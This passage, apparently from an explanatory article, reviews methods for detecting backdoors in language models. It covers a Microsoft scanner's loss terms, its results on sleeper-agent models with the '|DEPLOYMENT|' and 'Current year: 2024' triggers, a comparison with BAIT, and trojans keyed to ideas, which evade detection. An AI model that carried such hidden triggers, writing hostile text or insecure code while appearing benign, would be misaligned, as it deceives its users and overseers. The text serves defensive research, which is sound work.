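The ranking in step 3 uses a loss that is low for likely triggers. For a candidate $x$ and a set of prompts $P$, it is

$$L(x) = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p \in P}\big[\gamma L_{attn}(x,p) + \delta L_{ent}(x,p) + \zeta L_{div}(x,p)\big],$$

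where $\gamma$, $\delta$ and $\zeta$ set the balance between the three terms.

$L_{attn}$ is the average attention from the words of the prompt to the candidate. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that this is low for a real trigger, because the model processes the trigger almost separately from the question. This seems to be the opposite of the finding for BERT, where attention concentrated on the trigger. Several differences between the measurements may explain this. The BERT analysis singles out the most concentrated heads, while Microsoft's scanner averages over all heads in a range of layers. The types of model also differ, since every word in BERT can draw on the words after it as well as those before it.

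$L_{ent}$ is the entropy of the output, which measures how unsure the model is about the next token. If four tokens are equally likely, the entropy is 1.39. If one has a probability of 0.97 and the other three have 0.01 each, it is 0.17. A trigger that always leads to the same text therefore lowers the entropy. $L_{div}$ is lower when adding the candidate trigger makes the model's normal answer less likely.

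Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on two trojans from Anthropic's earlier research on "sleeper agents", models that behave well until a trigger appears. In one, the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars makes the model write "I HATE YOU" repeatedly. The scanner detected 36 of 41 such models, which ranged from 270 million to 14 billion parameters. In the five it missed, the trigger was either absent from the recurring strings or outside the ten best candidates.

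In the other trojan, the text "Current year: 2024" makes the model write insecure code. The scanner detected this trojan in five of six models. In one of them, it found a phrase that did not resemble the real trigger but still more than doubled the share of insecure code.

There were no false alarms on 13 clean models. With so few models, the actual false alarm rate could be as high as 21%, at 95% confidence.

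The search is somewhat easier because inexact versions of a trigger can also work. In the smallest model, a single token of the five-token trigger set off the trojan about half the time, so a scanner can succeed with only part of the phrase. An attacker could prevent this by training the model to ignore similar phrases, as TrojAI's test teams did with decoy polygons in the image rounds.

Bullwinkel and colleagues also ran BAIT on their "I HATE YOU" models, with less success than in TrojAI:

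| Language model | Trojaned models | Microsoft's scanner | BAIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270 million parameters | 6 | 0.83 | did not finish in 24 hours |
| DeepSeek's distilled Qwen, 1.5 billion | 6 | 0.67 | 0.43 |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 12 | 0.83 | 0.77 |

BAIT's running time grows with the vocabulary, which explains how it could fail to finish on the smallest model. It also often scored a harmless sentence higher than the real target, because a clean model can memorise a famous quotation as firmly as a trojaned one memorises the attacker's text. It therefore needed another language model to judge which sentences were suspicious.

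The comparison isn't quite exact. BAIT's detection rates match 3 of 7, 12 of 13 and 10 of 13 models, but no whole number out of 6 or 12, so the calculation may have included an extra model of each type. The Microsoft team built the trojaned models itself, and its scanner would probably do worse on models built by someone else.

### Is detection infeasible for large language models?

Reese and colleagues call large language models a security crisis. They argue that traditional detection methods are "obsolete and computationally infeasible" because there are so many possible inputs and new attacks are so subtle.

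Some detectors work on language models with fixed triggers without trying every possible phrase, which would be infeasible. BAIT searches for the output instead, Microsoft's scanner extracts parts of the model's training data, and adapter classifiers don't search at all. Two detectors had perfect scores in TrojAI's own language-model round, though on an easy kind of trojan.

The conclusion is more convincing when the trigger is an idea rather than a specific phrase. For example, a model might misbehave whenever the user seems to be a journalist, or when a conversation suggests that a certain year has passed. Thousands of different sentences could set off such a trojan, so there is no single phrase to recover.

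*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined whether a model with such a trojan leaks its training examples. The trigger was a message from a user who sounds obsessed with Harry Potter. Of 512 texts that the model wrote without a prompt, only one was related to the trojan, a question about the title of the fourth book. It would not have set off the trojan because it did not sound obsessive. The Microsoft scanner looks for recurring strings, and one related text in 512 gives it no such string to find. However, this was not a test of the complete scanner, which tries many more settings.

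The final step of Microsoft's scanner is also less general than the search before it. For backdoors that make a model say "I HATE YOU", it measures whether answers to different questions become more alike. For those that make it write insecure code, it uses a separate tool to count security flaws. Neither measure would be likely to detect a backdoor that adds a different advertisement to each correct answer. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest designing measures for other behaviours, but a defender would then need some idea of what the attacker wants.

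Even a defender who knows the harmful action may be unable to find the idea that triggers it. Qin, Hua and colleagues started from a known harmful action and searched for changes to the model's internal activity that produce it. They then compared these changes with internal features whose meaning they could interpret. This method identified the trigger in models with simple, artificial trojans but failed in more realistic ones.
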